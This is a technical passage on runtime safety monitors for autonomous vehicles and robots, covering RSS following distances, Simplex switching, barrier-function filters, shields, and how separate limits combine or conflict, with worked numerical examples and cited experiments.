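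Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour). The rear car responds in half a second, may accelerate at 0.3 g in the meantime (g is the acceleration due to gravity), and can brake at 0.6 g. The front car can brake at 1 g. The rear car covers 12.9 metres while responding and 59.5 metres while braking, and the front car stops in 31.9 metres. The safe gap is therefore about 40.5 metres.

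When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must follow the RSS "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and after that it must brake at *b_r* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, provided the front car does not reverse or brake harder than *b_f*. *Slow Down, Move Over*, a case study from 2023, formally verifies the rules for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other.

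RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident, which its inventors present as an interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. This is weaker than guaranteeing no accidents, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them all from driving into it, and the only sure way to avoid that situation is to stay parked. If b_f is infinite, the rear car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which makes normal traffic impossible. But if b_f is too low, the car ahead can brake harder than the proof assumes, and the guarantee no longer holds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values, so part of defining this envelope is a public decision about acceptable risk.

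Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined how the formula works on real roads. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 g, the safe gap in the example above grows from 40.5 to 695 metres. Across all the braking strengths they considered, the safe gap at 25 metres per second ranged from 1.4 to 727 metres. The gap needed in the worst case would be too long to be practical on a dry summer day.

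They also found that the original formula misses some collisions because it compares only where the two cars come to rest. Its proof is correct but assumes that the rear car brakes less strongly than the front one, which isn't true of some ordinary pairs of cars. If the rear car brakes at 0.6 g and the front car at no more than 0.3 g, the original formula gives a safe gap of zero, because the rear car stops in a much shorter distance. But the rear car is still accelerating while the front car brakes, so it would hit the front car before either stopped. The corrected formula requires a gap of 2.2 metres.

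To deal with changing conditions, Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small classes, such as flat dry road or icy hill, each with its own proven envelope. The uncertainty is then in choosing the right class. *VLM-CASE* (2026) likewise argues that values fixed at design time are either unsafe or too cautious, and proposes using a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to adapt the envelope to its surroundings. This could reduce unnecessary caution, but it also lets a learned component set the limit. Unless a verified bound restricts what the model can change, it could misread the road and make the envelope too large.

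### Harms that are hard to describe as states

The first premise of the argument for runtime limits is that someone can express the harm as a bound on states or commands. RSS satisfies this premise because a collision can be defined in terms of positions. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) goes further and calls failure "often straightforward to define", though whether that is true depends on the harm.

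An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait, but it needs only a different backup set. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circle that a fixed-wing aircraft can fly safely and repeatedly. At 60 metres per second and a bank of 30 degrees, the radius is v²/(g·tan 30°), or about 640 metres, so the aircraft needs a clear area roughly 1.3 kilometres across. The race-track vehicle used by Wang and colleagues also had to keep moving, at 0.1 metres per second or more. Its backup controller slowed it to about that speed and steered it away from the edge.

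The aircraft burns fuel, so it cannot circle safely forever. The harm is still easy to write down, but engineers have to add fuel to the state and include a route to a runway in the envelope. A spacecraft can avoid this problem, since some orbits need no thrust.

In the car-and-wall model, a car standing still in front of the wall is always safe. If the wall is the only listed hazard, a backup controller could stop the car on a railway crossing without breaking any rule. Hobbs and colleagues specify that a vehicle should come to rest "in a safe location", but someone still has to define which locations are safe.

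Engineers can easily define this harm by forbidding any state in which the car is stopped with part of it on the crossing. A car 5 metres long may then enter only if there will be at least 5 metres free on the far side, so the envelope has to restrict the car before it reaches the tracks. An engine failure could still strand the car, so the designers also have to decide which failures the envelope should allow for. If the rule should apply only when a train is coming, they can write it in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that depend on time. But calculating a safe set would not have revealed that the crossing was missing from the list of hazards.

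A robot can hand a patient the wrong medicine while moving slowly, gripping the box gently and touching nobody. The same positions and forces would be correct with a different box or a different patient, so limits on them cannot distinguish the error from correct behaviour. To describe the harm as a state, engineers would need variables for the drug, the dose, and the patient's identity, allergies and other medicines, and a rule for how these combine.

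In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) distinguish semantic safety from physical safety, which means avoiding collisions and excessive forces. Their examples of semantically unsafe actions include serving peanuts to someone with an allergy and handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. They consider it extremely challenging to define a state space that covers both the physical scene and its meaning, and infeasible to list all the rules. The harm may also come long after the action, when the robot could be in another room.

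Several other harms in their survey have no accepted description as states either. A robot may make an insulting gesture, record someone in a private moment, or sweep rubbish under a rug to make a room look clean. Each involves physical movement, but is harmful because of a social norm, a lack of consent or an intention to deceive. The first premise does not currently hold for such harms, however good the monitor and the backup controller are.

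Some designers try to let people state limits in ordinary language. *From Words to Safety* (2025) found in experiments that a mobile robot whose safety filter used only geometry seldom followed rules about what objects meant. A system that translated spoken or written rules into forbidden regions did better, but it could enlarge a region so much that the robot could no longer reach its goal.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested whether a learned filter could keep a robot arm away from one named object while allowing it to touch another. In a grabbing task, the arm touched the permitted object in 74 per cent of runs and the forbidden one in 26 per cent. In a wiping task, the figures were 56 and 38 per cent. The filter responded to the instruction, but the arm still touched the forbidden object in at least a quarter of runs, which is far too often for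 a verified limit. Rules for language-model planners also start from words, so interpreting them is difficult in the same way.

A robot can also ask a person for help. Sinha and colleagues describe robots that hand over control when they detect an unfamiliar or hazardous situation. This works only if the robot detects its own uncertainty, so it fails when the robot is confident about the wrong box. Asking too often overwhelms the operators and delays the work.

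Designers can also narrow the task until a simple rule covers much of the harm. A hospital could allow its robot to release a box only if the barcode matches an entry on the drug list of the patient whose wristband it has just scanned. A program small enough for engineers to verify can check that rule. The rule would stop the robot from handing over an unlisted drug, but it would not catch a drug that a doctor had listed by mistake.

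## How a monitor enforces a limit on one node

To enforce a limit, a monitor must be able to check it and to change what the machine does early enough to prevent a violation. In the earlier example of a car approaching a wall, x₁ is the car's position (negative in front of the wall), x₂ is its speed towards the wall, and the command u runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full acceleration). If the units are metres and seconds, full braking reduces the speed by 1 metre per second each second. While the car moves forward, it is inside the envelope as long as h = −2x₁ − x₂² is zero or positive.

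The car's spare distance is half of h. In the examples below, the primary controller always requests u = 1, as a faulty or badly trained controller might, and the limit must still hold.

### Switching to a backup controller

Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, written under Sha, presents it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The Boeing 777 works on this principle, according to *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021). The 777 runs a complex controller that performs well in a wide range of conditions, alongside a simpler one that uses the older 747's control laws and keeps the aircraft within the 747's envelope. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) still put a Simplex layer around learned controllers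 in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*.

For the car, the backup controller is full braking, and the decision rule is

u = −1 if h ≤ ε, and otherwise u = the primary controller's request

where ε is a safety margin. (Hobbs and colleagues print the condition for starting the backup as h ≥ ε. Taken literally, that would brake the car deep inside the envelope and leave the primary in charge at the edge. Their explanation has the backup start near the boundary, so the inequality must point the other way.)

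With a monitor that watched continuously and brakes that acted at once, ε could be zero, because full braking stops h from falling any further. A real monitor checks the state once every Δ seconds, and the backup needs a reaction time τ before its braking takes hold. Suppose h is just above the margin at one check. The primary keeps control until the next check and for τ seconds after it, so it can accelerate for T = Δ + τ. In that time the speed rises from x₂ to x₂ + T and the car covers x₂T + T²/2. Putting both into the formula for h gives the most that h can lose:

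ε = 2(x₂T + T²/2) + (x₂ + T)² − x₂² = 4x₂T + 2T²

If a monitor checks ten times a second and the brakes act instantly, T is 0.1 seconds. At 1.8 metres per second, the margin is 0.74. Two metres from the wall, h is 0.76, which is above the margin, so the monitor lets the car accelerate. A tenth of a second later, the car is moving at 1.9 metres per second, 1.815 metres from the wall, and h has fallen to 0.02. This is below the margin, so the backup applies the brakes. The car takes 1.805 metres to stop, which leaves one centimetre.

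Suppose instead that the brakes take 0.05 seconds to act and the designers forgot this. The monitor makes the same decisions, but the car is 1.72 metres from the wall and moving at 1.95 metres per second when braking begins, so it hits the wall at about 0.6 metres per second. For T = 0.15 the correct margin is 1.125, which would have made the monitor call for the brakes one check earlier. If the backup program runs only once per period, τ can be as long as Δ, and the margin has to cover two periods.

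This margin allows for the worst command the primary could give. Hobbs and colleagues describe an algorithm that instead tests each command the primary gives. The monitor calculates the state the car would be in one period later, passes the command if that state is inside the envelope, and otherwise applies the backup. At 1.8 metres per second with h at 0.5, it blocks full acceleration, which would lower h by 0.74, but allows coasting, which lowers h by 0.36. With the fixed margin, the monitor would have braked in both cases.

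Either way, the calculation assumes that the backup still works as it did when the engineers analysed it. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure changes how the machine moves, so a Simplex design that copes with software faults may not work for the damaged machine.

### Handing control back

After the backup has acted, the monitor needs a rule for returning control to the primary. An unlatched monitor returns control as soon as the condition that triggered the backup clears, while a latched monitor waits for a separate release condition.

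Hobbs and colleagues simulate a car that starts at rest 1.75 metres from the wall, with ten decisions a second and a primary that always requests full acceleration. Their one-step test is unlatched, which can lead to rapid switching between the primary and the backup. The car accelerates for 1.3 seconds and brakes for 1.1. It is then moving so slowly that another tenth of a second of acceleration is safe, so the monitor allows it, and the backup has to brake again. For the rest of the simulation, the car rocks over the last centimetre before the wall as the command flips between u = 1 and u = −1 every 0.2 seconds. The car never breaks the limit, but such rapid switching, which engineers call chattering and try hard to avoid, would soon wear out any gearbox.

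A latch suppresses rapid switching between the main controller and the backup by keeping the backup in control once it takes over. Auto GCAS continues its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft's path is clear of the ground. Other systems keep the backup in control for a fixed time, or until a person has looked at the problem and returned control. A longer hold means more time without the main controller, which performs better.

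*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for safe robots, defines the release condition as a region. Its example is a surveillance drone that must stay inside a tube around its planned path. The monitor samples the drone's state once per period and switches to the backup if the drone could leave the tube before the next sample. The backup then has to bring the drone into a smaller region inside the tube before the primary gets control back. In the experiments, a controller from PX4, a third-party autopilot, overshot at high speed and flew paths that ran into obstacles, and a learned controller sometimes strayed dangerously from a figure of eight. Both flew well for most of the mission, so a switch without a return would give up a mostly good controller for the rest of the flight because of a brief failure.

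The margin formula gives a suitable region for the car. If the primary should have at least one second before the backup can interrupt it again, h must cover 1.1 seconds of full acceleration, which is one second plus the ordinary margin for T = 0.1. For a standing car, this means h = 2 × 1.1² = 2.42, or 1.21 metres from the wall. The backup would have to reverse the car to that distance and stop it before handing over. This prevents the rapid switching but not the repetition, because a primary that always requests full acceleration will drive at the wall again whenever it regains control.

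### Correcting the command

A safety filter has no need to choose between two controllers. At every moment it issues the command closest to the request that still satisfies a condition on h. For the car:

choose u between −1 and 1 to minimise (u − u_requested)², subject to dh/dt + α·h ≥ 0

The designer picks α, a positive number. The condition allows h to fall, but no faster than α times its current value. Starting from h(0), h(t) is therefore at least h(0)·e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. A function h is a control barrier function if there is always an available command that meets such a condition.

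The rate of change of h for the moving car is −2x₂(1 + u). Substituting this and solving for u gives

−2x₂(1 + u) + α·h ≥ 0, and therefore u ≤ α·h/(2x₂) − 1

The filter therefore passes any request below this ceiling and lowers any higher request to it. Inside the envelope the ceiling is never below −1, so full braking always satisfies the condition and the filter can always output a command that does. The table compares the commands at 2 metres from the wall when the primary requests u = 1. The switch uses the margin for T = 0.1.

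| Speed | h | Switch | Filter, α = 1 | Filter, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 3.00 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.8 | 0.76 | 1 | −0.79 | 0.06 |
| 1.9 | 0.39 | −1 | −0.90 | −0.49 |
| 2.0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At 1.8 metres per second the switch still allows full acceleration, while the filter with α = 1 is already braking hard. With a larger α, the filter intervenes later and more abruptly, so it behaves more like the switch.

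Raising α can make the filter unsafe, because the proof that h never reaches zero assumes that the filter updates its command continuously, whereas a computer holds each command for a whole period. With α = 20, the ceiling at 1.9 metres per second is about 1.05, so the filter allows full acceleration. A tenth of a second later, h has fallen from 0.39 to −0.39 and the crash is inevitable. A filter therefore needs a margin for its period, as a switch does.

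The method also requires that the command affect the rate at which h changes. The simpler function h = −x₁ would express the rule x₁ ≤ 0, but its rate of change is −x₂, which the filter cannot immediately alter by changing u. The function must therefore also include the speed, which again requires computing an envelope. For a machine with several commands, such as steering and braking, the filter solves the same minimisation with one condition for each limit. If the commands enter the equations of motion linearly, this is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly.

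If engineers have computed the envelope in advance, the filter works without a backup controller. Hobbs and colleagues still recommend one, because a gust or a skid can push the system into a state where no command satisfies the conditions.

### Shields for discrete actions

Many nodes choose from a list of actions, such as "turn left" or "wait", so a filter cannot make an unsafe action safer by adjusting it slightly. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) built monitors called shields for such nodes in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. A preemptive shield comes before the controller and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield comes after the controller and replaces unsafe choices.

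Engineers compute a shield by treating safety as a game between the machine and its environment. In each round, the environment makes a move and then the machine picks an action. The machine loses if the game reaches an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which the machine can avoid losing whatever the environment does. It is the counterpart of the viability kernel for systems that move in discrete steps.

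Suppose a warehouse robot moves on this floor, one cell at a time. It can go left, right, up or down, or wait.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | Floor | Floor | Floor | Floor |
| Row B | Floor | Belt, moving right | Belt, moving right | Stairwell |

The belt carries the robot one cell to the right in each step, whatever the robot commands. The robot must never be in B4, the stairwell. To find the winning region, the computer starts with all the other cells and removes any cell where no action keeps the robot among the remaining cells. The belt always carries the robot from B3 to B4, so the computer removes B3. It then removes B2, because the belt always carries the robot from B2 to B3. In each of the five remaining cells, waiting keeps the robot among those cells, so the calculation ends.

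The shield then forbids moving down from A2, A3 and A4, and moving right from B1. A monitor that checked only whether the next step led into the stairwell would let the robot enter B2, after which nothing could prevent it from falling two steps later.

Once the preemptive shield exists, a post-posed shield needs very little further work. According to *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), it can choose any action on the preemptive shield's list, but it should keep the controller's choice whenever that is on the list. If the robot in A3 requests "down", the shield might substitute "wait".

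Alshiekh and colleagues write the rules in temporal logic, so a shield can enforce limits on sequences of states as well as on single states. In one of their examples, a valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The shield enforces this by tracking the time since the valve opened as part of its own state. Designers can also use the shield while the controller is still learning.

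The guarantee holds only if the model of the environment used in the game includes everything the real environment might do. The shield therefore closes B2 and B3 all day, even if the belt runs for only an hour. A buzzer that sounded one step before the belt started would give the robot time to step off, so a recalculated shield would open both cells while the buzzer was silent. A sensor that reported only whether the belt was running would not help, because the belt could start while the robot was standing on it.

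### Comparing the effects on the task

A switch intervenes rarely, but it replaces the whole command. Hobbs and colleagues say the results can include worn actuators and uncomfortable passengers, for instance in a car whose monitor can only brake at full force. A filter intervenes earlier and more gently. In the table, with α = 1, it halves the requested acceleration at 1 metre per second, before the car is in any danger. The effect of a shield depends on which other actions are on the list. Replacing "down" with "wait" may delay the robot by one step or prevent it from completing its delivery.

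The switch needs the least computing, because it only looks up h or simulates one backup manoeuvre and compares the result with a margin. The filter solves an optimisation problem in every period. If the commands do not enter the equations linearly, that problem is no longer a quadratic program. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that it is then difficult to guarantee an answer before the period ends. The filter cannot use a late answer. A shield does nearly all its computing in advance. The amount of computing depends on the rule and on a coarse model of the surroundings. Irrelevant details, such as the colour of the parcels in the warehouse, add nothing to it, but each relevant addition, such as a second robot, multiplies the number of states.

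Hobbs and colleagues associate chattering with switches and say that a filter's output varies smoothly, but Jäger and colleagues count it among the drawbacks of filters, because small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the condition on and off repeatedly. The car example gives some support to both views. If the car is 2 metres from the wall, moving at 1.8 metres per second, and the sensor reads 1.85, the switch goes from full acceleration to full braking, a change of 2. The filter's command changes by about 0.06 with α = 1 and by 0.28 with α = 5. A filter therefore chatters much less than a switch, but one with a high α still passes on a good deal of the sensor noise.

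Deadlock is the opposite problem, in which the limit holds but the machine makes no progress. Suppose the warehouse robot has to deliver a parcel to B3. It requests "down" from A3, the shield substitutes "wait", and the robot requests "down" again, possibly forever. A filter can also deadlock a robot whose goal is directly behind an obstacle, if the nearest safe command to "straight ahead" is "stop". Some engineers avoid hard switching by blending the two controllers' commands, with more weight on the backup near the boundary. Jäger and colleagues warn that blending can bring the system to rest where nobody intended. If the primary controller's command is 1, the backup's is −1 and each has half the weight, the car receives a command of zero.

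None of this breaks a safety rule, so something other than the safety rules has to ensure progress. In a hierarchy, the node can report to the level above that it cannot carry out its command, as a 4D/RCS node does when a fallen tree blocks its corridor. The upper node can then change the goal.

Over-caution is harder to remove, because every margin in this section adds to it. If the monitor checked once a second instead of ten times, the car at 1.8 metres per second would need a margin of 9.2, so the backup would start braking with 4.6 metres to spare. Jackson and colleagues call a monitor tolerant if it intervenes only when it has to, and sensitive if it prevents the harm across a wide range of conditions. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a monitor can be perfectly sensitive by never letting the car move or perfectly tolerant by never intervening.

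The engineers of Auto GCAS measured how much caution pilots would accept. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots flew toward the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers used the results to set a criterion that a recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late. One pilot thought that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, which would leave them without its protection.

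### Several backups for one robot

A single backup controller also makes a system overcautious, as with the car that can only brake when a swerve would have worked. In October 2026, Jäger and colleagues published a Simplex design with several backups, which they tested on a wheeled parcel-delivery robot. The robot follows a path along the pavement at up to 1.5 metres per second and must stay within 1 metre of that path.

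Before the robot runs, a program computes the states from which each backup is certain to recover. Those states depend on how sharply the path bends, so the program repeats the calculation for many narrow ranges of curvature. The new monitor estimates the curvature of the stretch ahead and applies only the results for that range. This leaves a larger safe region than a conventional design, which would keep only the states that are safe on every possible bend. The monitor predicts where the primary's command would take the robot and passes the command if at least one backup could recover from there.

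Once a backup is in control, the monitor may replace it only with one that recovers faster. This keeps the number of changes finite and rules out chattering between backups. The primary regains control when the robot is inside a small core region around the path. The monitor can shrink this region further to prevent rapid switching, but doing so made no consistent difference in the simulations.

The two backups were versions of one simple steering rule, which aims at a point further along the path. The slower one drove at 1 metre per second and could recover from more states than the faster one, which drove at 1.5. Jäger and colleagues tested them by injecting a fault that reversed the primary's steering. In the first simulations, the robot moved exactly as the equations in the proof assumed, and the monitor looked one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead. The robot stayed within 1 metre of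 the path in all 4,000 runs. The monitor took over at an average of 0.39 metres from the path with only the faster backup, and at 0.44 metres with both. Adding the slower backup therefore gave the primary about 5 centimetres more room, a modest reduction in over-caution.

On the physical robot, looking one period ahead failed badly. The wheels slipped and the motors took time to respond, neither of which was in the equations, and in the worst case the robot ended up more than 11 metres from its path. Longer predictions helped:

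| Periods ahead | One backup: greatest deviation | Two backups: greatest deviation | Was the 1-metre limit broken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.44 m | 10.82 m | Yes, in every configuration |
| 5 | 2.31 m | 1.96 m | Yes, in every configuration |
| 10 | 0.94 m | 1.11 m | Only with two backups |
| 15 | 0.68 m | 0.58 m | No |

With a prediction of ten periods, each backup kept the robot within the limit when used alone, but using both together led to violations. Jäger and colleagues traced these to moments when the monitor switched directly to the faster backup during a recovery. This switching had reduced over-caution in simulation, but it also used up safety margin that the real robot needed. Only a prediction of 15 periods, or 0.75 seconds, kept the robot within the limit in every configuration. The robot then strayed no more than 0.68 metres of the 1 metre allowed, so some of the over-caution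 had returned as unused margin.

With the 15-period setting, the monitor intervened 70 times without a violation. By the reasoning applied earlier to the Auto GCAS test flights, that supports a failure rate below about one in 23, on circular tracks with one type of fault. The experiment does firmly establish that the monitor is fast enough. Over more than 81,000 decisions, it took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a 50-millisecond period.

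In a final test, the primary was a neural network trained on recordings of a human operator driving. Over three runs on an urban track, the backups took over about once per run, for about a second each time, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. The monitor used a look-ahead of 12 periods. In the tests with injected faults, a look-ahead of 10 periods had failed and one of 15 had worked.

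## Whether limits on separate nodes add up to a safe system

The parcel-delivery robot had one limit, but a surveillance drone may need separate limits on its route planner, flight controller and battery, each with its own monitor. The third premise of the argument for runtime limits is that the drone as a whole is safe if every node keeps to its own limit. However, a node often cannot keep to its limit without help from another node.

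### Contracts between nodes

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider a small ground rover that must never run out of power. Its mission-planning node picks the next target, and its navigation node steers there. When the battery runs low, the planner's backup controller sends the rover back to the power station it visited most recently. The rover reaches the station only if the navigation node uses no more energy than the battery still holds, which the planner does not control.

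Assume–guarantee reasoning makes this dependence explicit. Every node has a contract, which consists of a guarantee and the assumptions under which the guarantee holds. The practical benefit, as *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) explains, is that engineers can develop a component that satisfies its contract independently of the other components. Phan and colleagues combine contracts with this rule:

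If node 1 guarantees q whenever p holds, and node 2 guarantees p unconditionally, then the two nodes together guarantee q.

For the rover, q means that the battery never runs flat, and p means that the drive back never takes more energy than the rover has spent since it left the station. The planner can calculate its switching threshold from p alone. Suppose the rover leaves the station with 100 units of charge and can use up to 2 units between checks. If it has spent F units and drives on for another period, it will have spent at most F + 2 and have at least 98 − F left. It can still return if

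98 − F ≥ F + 2, and therefore F ≤ 48

so the planner must turn the rover round once it has spent more than 48 units. Without p, the planner would need its own model of the terrain, the motors and the steering.

The word "unconditionally" in the rule prevents circular guarantees. If two robots each guaranteed to stay out of a doorway as long as the other stayed out, both could enter at once without either breaking its contract. Other versions of the rule allow mutual assumptions, but then the proof has to exclude this case.

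In the rover, only the navigation node's backup controller guarantees p. The node's primary controller may take a wasteful route, which does no harm until the planner orders a return. The navigation node must then switch to its backup too, although it has broken none of its own limits. Phan and colleagues call this coordinated switching. They consider a separate Simplex arrangement for each node inadequate because two independent monitors, each watching one node, would not detect the need to switch together.

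One central monitor for the whole rover would avoid the problem but scale badly. Each of n nodes can run its primary or its backup controller, so there are 2ⁿ combinations (1,024 for ten nodes), and each needs its own safe set. Contracts let engineers analyse one node at a time, provided that the backup controllers are also safe together, since every node might switch to its backup at once.

Real guarantees seldom hold with certainty. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper about agents built on language models, proposes contracts that each hold with a stated probability. The chance that at least one contract fails is then at most the sum of their separate chances of failure, even if the failures are related. If three contracts each fail in at most 1 per cent of runs, at least one of them fails in at most 3 per cent. In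 a hierarchy of 20 nodes with one contract each, this bound meets the system's target only if the contracts' failure limits are, on average, no more than one-twentieth of the system's limit.

### How SOTER builds a protected module

SOTER, the drone framework by Desai and colleagues, lets programmers combine protected nodes while keeping a proof that covers the whole system. A SOTER node is a program that runs at fixed times. It is defined by a name, the message channels it reads, the channels it writes, a rule that turns its inputs and stored state into outputs, and a timetable.

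A module consists of a primary controller, a backup controller, a monitor with a check period Δ, and two regions of states: the safe set and the smaller region inside it where the primary may have control back. The monitor switches to the backup if some command could take the system out of the safe set within 2Δ. The look-ahead covers two periods so that the backup runs at least once before that can happen. Desai and colleagues call a module well-formed if it meets these conditions:

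1. Both controllers run at least once every Δ seconds and write to the same channels.
2. The backup keeps the system in the safe set for as long as it is in control.
3. From anywhere in the safe set, the backup eventually brings the system into the smaller region and holds it there for at least Δ.
4. From the smaller region, no command can take the system out of the safe set within 2Δ.

A well-formed module provably never leaves its safe set. The proof does not use the third condition, which only ensures that the primary regains control. Apart from requirements on timing and channels, the conditions place no constraints on the primary's code. Engineers need to know the range of commands the primary can issue, and the proof covers the worst of them, as the fifth premise of the argument requires.

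The composition theorem extends this to several modules. If every module is well-formed, and no two share a node or write to the same channel, then all their limits hold at once. The proof is short because engineers check each module on the assumption that the rest of the system might do anything. The real modules do less than that, so joining them can only remove possible behaviours. Each SOTER module must therefore keep its limit without relying on the others, which makes it hard to build, whereas the rover's planner relied on navigation.

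### Three limits on one drone

Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a drone that patrols a city. They assumed that there was no wind, that obstacles stayed at their mapped positions, and that the drone's estimate of its own state could be trusted.

The planning module has to produce paths that miss every obstacle. Its primary was a third-party search program, and the researchers inserted bugs in it that sometimes sent the path through a building. The motion module has to follow the path without hitting anything. Its primary was the PX4 autopilot, and its backup came from a design tool. On a course of four points, the drone took 10 seconds on average with the autopilot alone, but could collide. It took 24 seconds with the backup alone and 14 with the monitor switching between the two.

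The battery module receives the path from the planner. Its primary passes the path on to the motion module unchanged, and its backup replaces it with a path that lands the drone. The monitor switches to the backup when

current charge − largest possible use within 2Δ < charge needed to land

If landing from the drone's maximum height takes 15 per cent of the battery and the drone can use at most 2 per cent within 2Δ, it lands once the charge falls below 17 per cent. The primary regains control when the charge is above 85 per cent. The battery module sits between the other two, so no two modules write to the same channel, as the theorem requires. With this wiring, an order to land also always replaces the planner's path.

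The battery limit nevertheless seems to need an assumption that the theorem does not allow, namely that the motion module will follow the landing path. A motion module that "might do anything" could instead hover until the battery ran out. The rover's planner needed a similar assumption about navigation. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a switch in one module may require a switch in another, but leave that coordination to future work.

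In 104 hours of simulation, the drone flew about 1,505 kilometres between random points. The primaries were in control more than 96 per cent of the time. The researchers counted 109 occasions on which a backup took over and averted a possible failure. They also counted 34 crashes, about one every three hours. If the crashes were separate from the 109 rescues, as the wording suggests, the backups failed in nearly a quarter of the cases where the drone needed them.

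In all 34 crashes the monitor had switched correctly, but the computer did not run the backup in time. The proof that the three limits combine correctly assumes that each node runs on schedule, and none of the limits covers such delays. The experiment used the timers of an ordinary operating system. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when programs run, would prevent these crashes. That is plausible, but they did not test it. They also flew the software on a real drone, a 3DR Iris, but report flight hours and crash counts only for the simulation.

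### When two sound limits conflict

Suppose a car on a single-lane road must stay at least 30 metres behind the car ahead and must not drop below 15 metres per second. One monitor could enforce the distance by braking, and another could enforce the speed by preventing the car from braking. If the car ahead stops and stays there, the car behind cannot obey both limits.

The conflict begins before the car breaks either limit. With brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second each second, it needs 22.5 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, so the distance monitor has to start braking 52.5 metres behind the stopped car. At that point the acceleration u must satisfy

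distance limit: u ≤ −5

speed limit: u ≥ 0

and no number does both. If the car holds its speed, it crosses the 30-metre boundary a second and a half later.

In the language of envelopes, let C₁ and C₂ be the constraint sets of the two limits, and let K(C) be the viability kernel of a constraint set C. Then

K(C₁ ∩ C₂) ⊆ K(C₁) ∩ K(C₂)

where ∩ means "both at once" and ⊆ means "is contained in". The right-hand side contains the states from which the car can keep either limit if it ignores the other. The left-hand side contains the states from which it can keep both, and it can be much smaller. Once the car ahead has stopped for good it is empty, because the car behind must eventually break one of the limits however far away it is.

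SOTER's theorem does not contradict this, because it applies only to modules with separate outputs, and both monitors would have to command the brakes. An engineer therefore cannot use the theorem to check whether two limits on the same brakes conflict.

A method from September 2026 does answer that question, for a single moment. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, studied groups of robots whose safety filters have to satisfy many conditions at once, such as keeping clear of several neighbours. When no command satisfies them all, an ordinary filter reports only that it found no solution. Sah and Keshavan write each condition as G_k·u + b_k ≥ 0, give it a weight λ_k of zero or more, with weights that sum to 1, and calculate

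M = the lowest value, over all weights, of [Σ λ_k·b_k + the highest value, over all available u, of Σ λ_k·G_k·u]

Some available command satisfies every condition exactly when M is zero or positive. For the car, the conditions are −u − 5 ≥ 0 and u ≥ 0. Weighting each by one half cancels u and gives an M of −2.5. The weights show which conditions conflict, and because u cancels out, more powerful brakes would not make these two compatible. A distance monitor designed for better brakes could brake later, but the same conflict would then occur closer to the stopped car.

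Sah and Keshavan also used the calculation to decide how much each of two approaching robots should do to avoid the other. Their method divides the work to maximise the room for manoeuvre of whichever robot has the least. In simulation, this cut the share of control steps with no permitted command from roughly 50 per cent to 6.2 per cent. It also cut the number of runs with a safety violation from 118 out of 160 to 24 out of 160, so 15 per cent of runs still broke a limit. The test also doesn't show whether a permitted command will exist later. The car in the example would pass it until just before the 52.5-metre mark, when it was already too late to keep both limits.

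### Ranking the limits or joining the monitors

The simplest remedy for conflicting limits is to rank them by priority. If distance ranks above speed, the car brakes to keep its distance, even if it then falls below its minimum speed. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends agreeing on such a ranking beforehand.

*SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) describes two delivery robots, each with three monitors that can trigger a backup action. If a collision is imminent, one robot waits for the other. At the edge of the permitted area, a robot skips to its next destination, and when its battery is low, it drives to the charging station. A robot can follow only one backup at a time, so the programmers had to combine the monitors' decisions by hand, ranking collisions first, the area boundary second and the battery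 third. A ranking like this guarantees only the top limit. A robot that waits long enough for its neighbour can run out of charge even though its battery monitor works correctly.

Engineers can also nest the limits so that one monitor normally acts before the system reaches the next one's limit. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines an aircraft flown by a neural network under a human safety pilot and two automatic monitors. One monitor checks quantities such as speed and angle of attack. The other prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside its permitted area. Designers must set this second monitor to act within the thresholds of both the pilot and the first monitor.

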